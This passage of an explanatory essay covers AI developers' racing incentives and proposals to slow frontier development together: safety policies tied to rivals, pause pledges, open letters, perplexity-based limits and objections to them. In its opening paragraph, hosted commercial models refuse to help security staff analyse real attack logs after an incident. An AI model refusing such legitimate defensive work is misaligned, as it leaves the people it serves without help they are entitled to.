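After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial hosted models refused requests that contained real attack commands, according to Commey. They did the analysis on their own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted there calls this overstated, because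 a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies have written the worry about rivals into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

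The reasoning is sensible up to a point, since a second company adds less danger by offering an ability that criminals can already get from the first. But five developers could each correctly conclude that their own adjustment adds little danger, even if all five together add a lot.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the company had narrowed the conditions for delaying a potentially catastrophic model. Under the new wording, quoted in Foxxe Labs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount, While Cross-Industry Collaboration Advances*, Anthropic will delay only while it believes it has a "significant lead".

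A company that is behind can reasonably say that its pause would achieve little. But if two developers with equally good models each pause only when they have a lead, neither will pause. This rule leads to the least caution when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has warned that such "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios.

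The change also shows that a company can break a public promise without suffering much for it. CSET lists public commitments among the signals that can reveal a company's intentions, but they work only if backing down would seriously hurt the company. Anthropic faced criticism for its reversal, though it doesn't seem to have lost much business.

### Attempts to wait together

A company that won't wait alone may still wait if its rivals do. Suppose two developers have similar models, and the numbers below show what one of them gains from each choice.

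| | The rival waits | The rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | 10 | 2 |
| The company releases | 8 | 6 |

The company should wait if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to wait. An agreement could help by making each side more confident that the other will wait, and inspectors could add to that confidence. If releasing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, the company would do better by releasing, whether or not its rival waited. Trusting the rival would then not make waiting worthwhile unless breaking the agreement carried a penalty of more than 2.

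In the autumn of 2026, some employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including OpenAI's Saachi Jain, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter arguing for developers to wait together. Employees can't commit their companies to waiting, but their support makes it harder to dismiss the idea as one company's strategy.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for a slowdown on 6 September. In an essay published by OpenAI, he wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", meaning it would hold off training more powerful models. He added that broader intervention was necessary. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he also argued that defenders would need powerful AI, and that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that OpenAI reported on the same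 day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday. The company had begun releasing Astra three days earlier.

Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. These evaluators could increase trust between rivals, because a company has more reason to believe an independent inspector than a competitor's own statements. Neither company committed to slowing down by a particular amount.

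On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company could adopt all of these measures and still release models as fast as before. According to The Next Web, the White House's separate framework for reviewing new models didn't cover open-weight models as of August.

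Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November, in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet "a certain concrete milestone", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). One possible milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Pachocki thinks this is urgent because AI could fundamentally improve its own training methods as early as 2027, as cash.ch's *OpenAI-Chefwissenschaftler schlägt gemeinsame Grenzen für KI vor* reports.

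The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) lists OpenAI's scores as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. These scores are all below 1, so they must use another scale, such as the logarithm of perplexity.

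A shared measure would let developers set a limit before training a model, and the limit would also apply to models they never release. But perplexity is an imperfect measure of danger. Pachocki concedes that it doesn't directly track the tasks people care about, and reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text and check that nobody had trained on it.

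The essay, which Altman called "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", doesn't specify a first limit. According to International Business Times, it also doesn't specify what the milestone is or who would verify that developers had reached it. Without verification, an agreement would do little to make either company in the example above more confident that the other will wait.

### Objections to an agreement between companies

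Competition law could make it hard for developers to agree to wait. An agreement between competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. Anthropic (2023) asked American regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law allows. Sharing a test for dangerous abilities is probably easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, because customers still benefit from competition. Governments could remove much of the uncertainty by setting the limits themselves.

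China is a harder problem because many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which American agreements don't bind. If American developers stopped for six months while Chinese developers kept their pace, a four-month lead would disappear. The lead might shrink more slowly, because some Chinese progress may depend on training on the answers of American models, and a pause would leave no new models to copy from.

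Anthropic's position on China complicates its appeal for global cooperation. In May 2026 it urged the United States to secure a 12-to-24-month lead over China in computing power, according to Robo Rhythms' *Anthropic Says 2028 Decides the US-China AI Race*. A longer lead would make it easier for American companies to pause, and Anthropic's policy makes a significant lead a condition for delaying. But a Chinese company could reasonably suspect that a joint slowdown was really meant to keep it behind.

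Leading companies have a similar interest at home, because an agreement that froze progress would preserve their position. Holding back a model's weights also protects their subscription income and control over customers, so a developer may restrict access more than is good for society, as Commey points out. A developer may also publish weights to undercut a competitor, leaving other people to bear the harm from misuse. Neither motive shows that a proposed limit is wrong, but both are good reasons for someone other than the companies to set it.

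Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on the ethics of AI, objects that an agreement among companies is not public agreement. Six chief executives can together accept a limit, and later drop it, without asking the people exposed to the risk. If a legislature adopted the same limit after public debate, the companies would need the legislature's consent to abandon it.

### The case against slowing down

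Some people think companies should not slow down together, since each can hold back a model that isn't ready while the others carry on. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra supports this view, since no agreement required it. But one company's caution can't stop another with poor judgement from releasing a dangerous model, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

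Opponents also argue that a slowdown can weaken defenders. Commey considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute for a withheld model. Withholding the model doesn't reduce what that state can do, but it may deprive hospitals and software maintainers of a useful tool. In that case, publishing the weights with safeguards is better if the yearly gains to defenders and other users, minus the yearly harm from extra misuse, exceed the yearly equivalent of any permanent loss. With Commey's discount rate of 35%, a net gain of 0.3 units a year would outweigh a permanent loss of up to about 0.86 units, but not one as large as the catastrophes that Pachocki and Amodei fear.

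This argument is also stronger against withholding a finished model than against delaying the next one. Once an attacker has a dangerous ability, defenders may need it too. But if no developer has trained a model with that ability yet, a limit that every developer kept wouldn't deprive defenders of anything attackers already had. The opponents' best reply is that some developer will break the limit, and none of the proposals made by November 2026 included a way to catch a developer that did so secretly.
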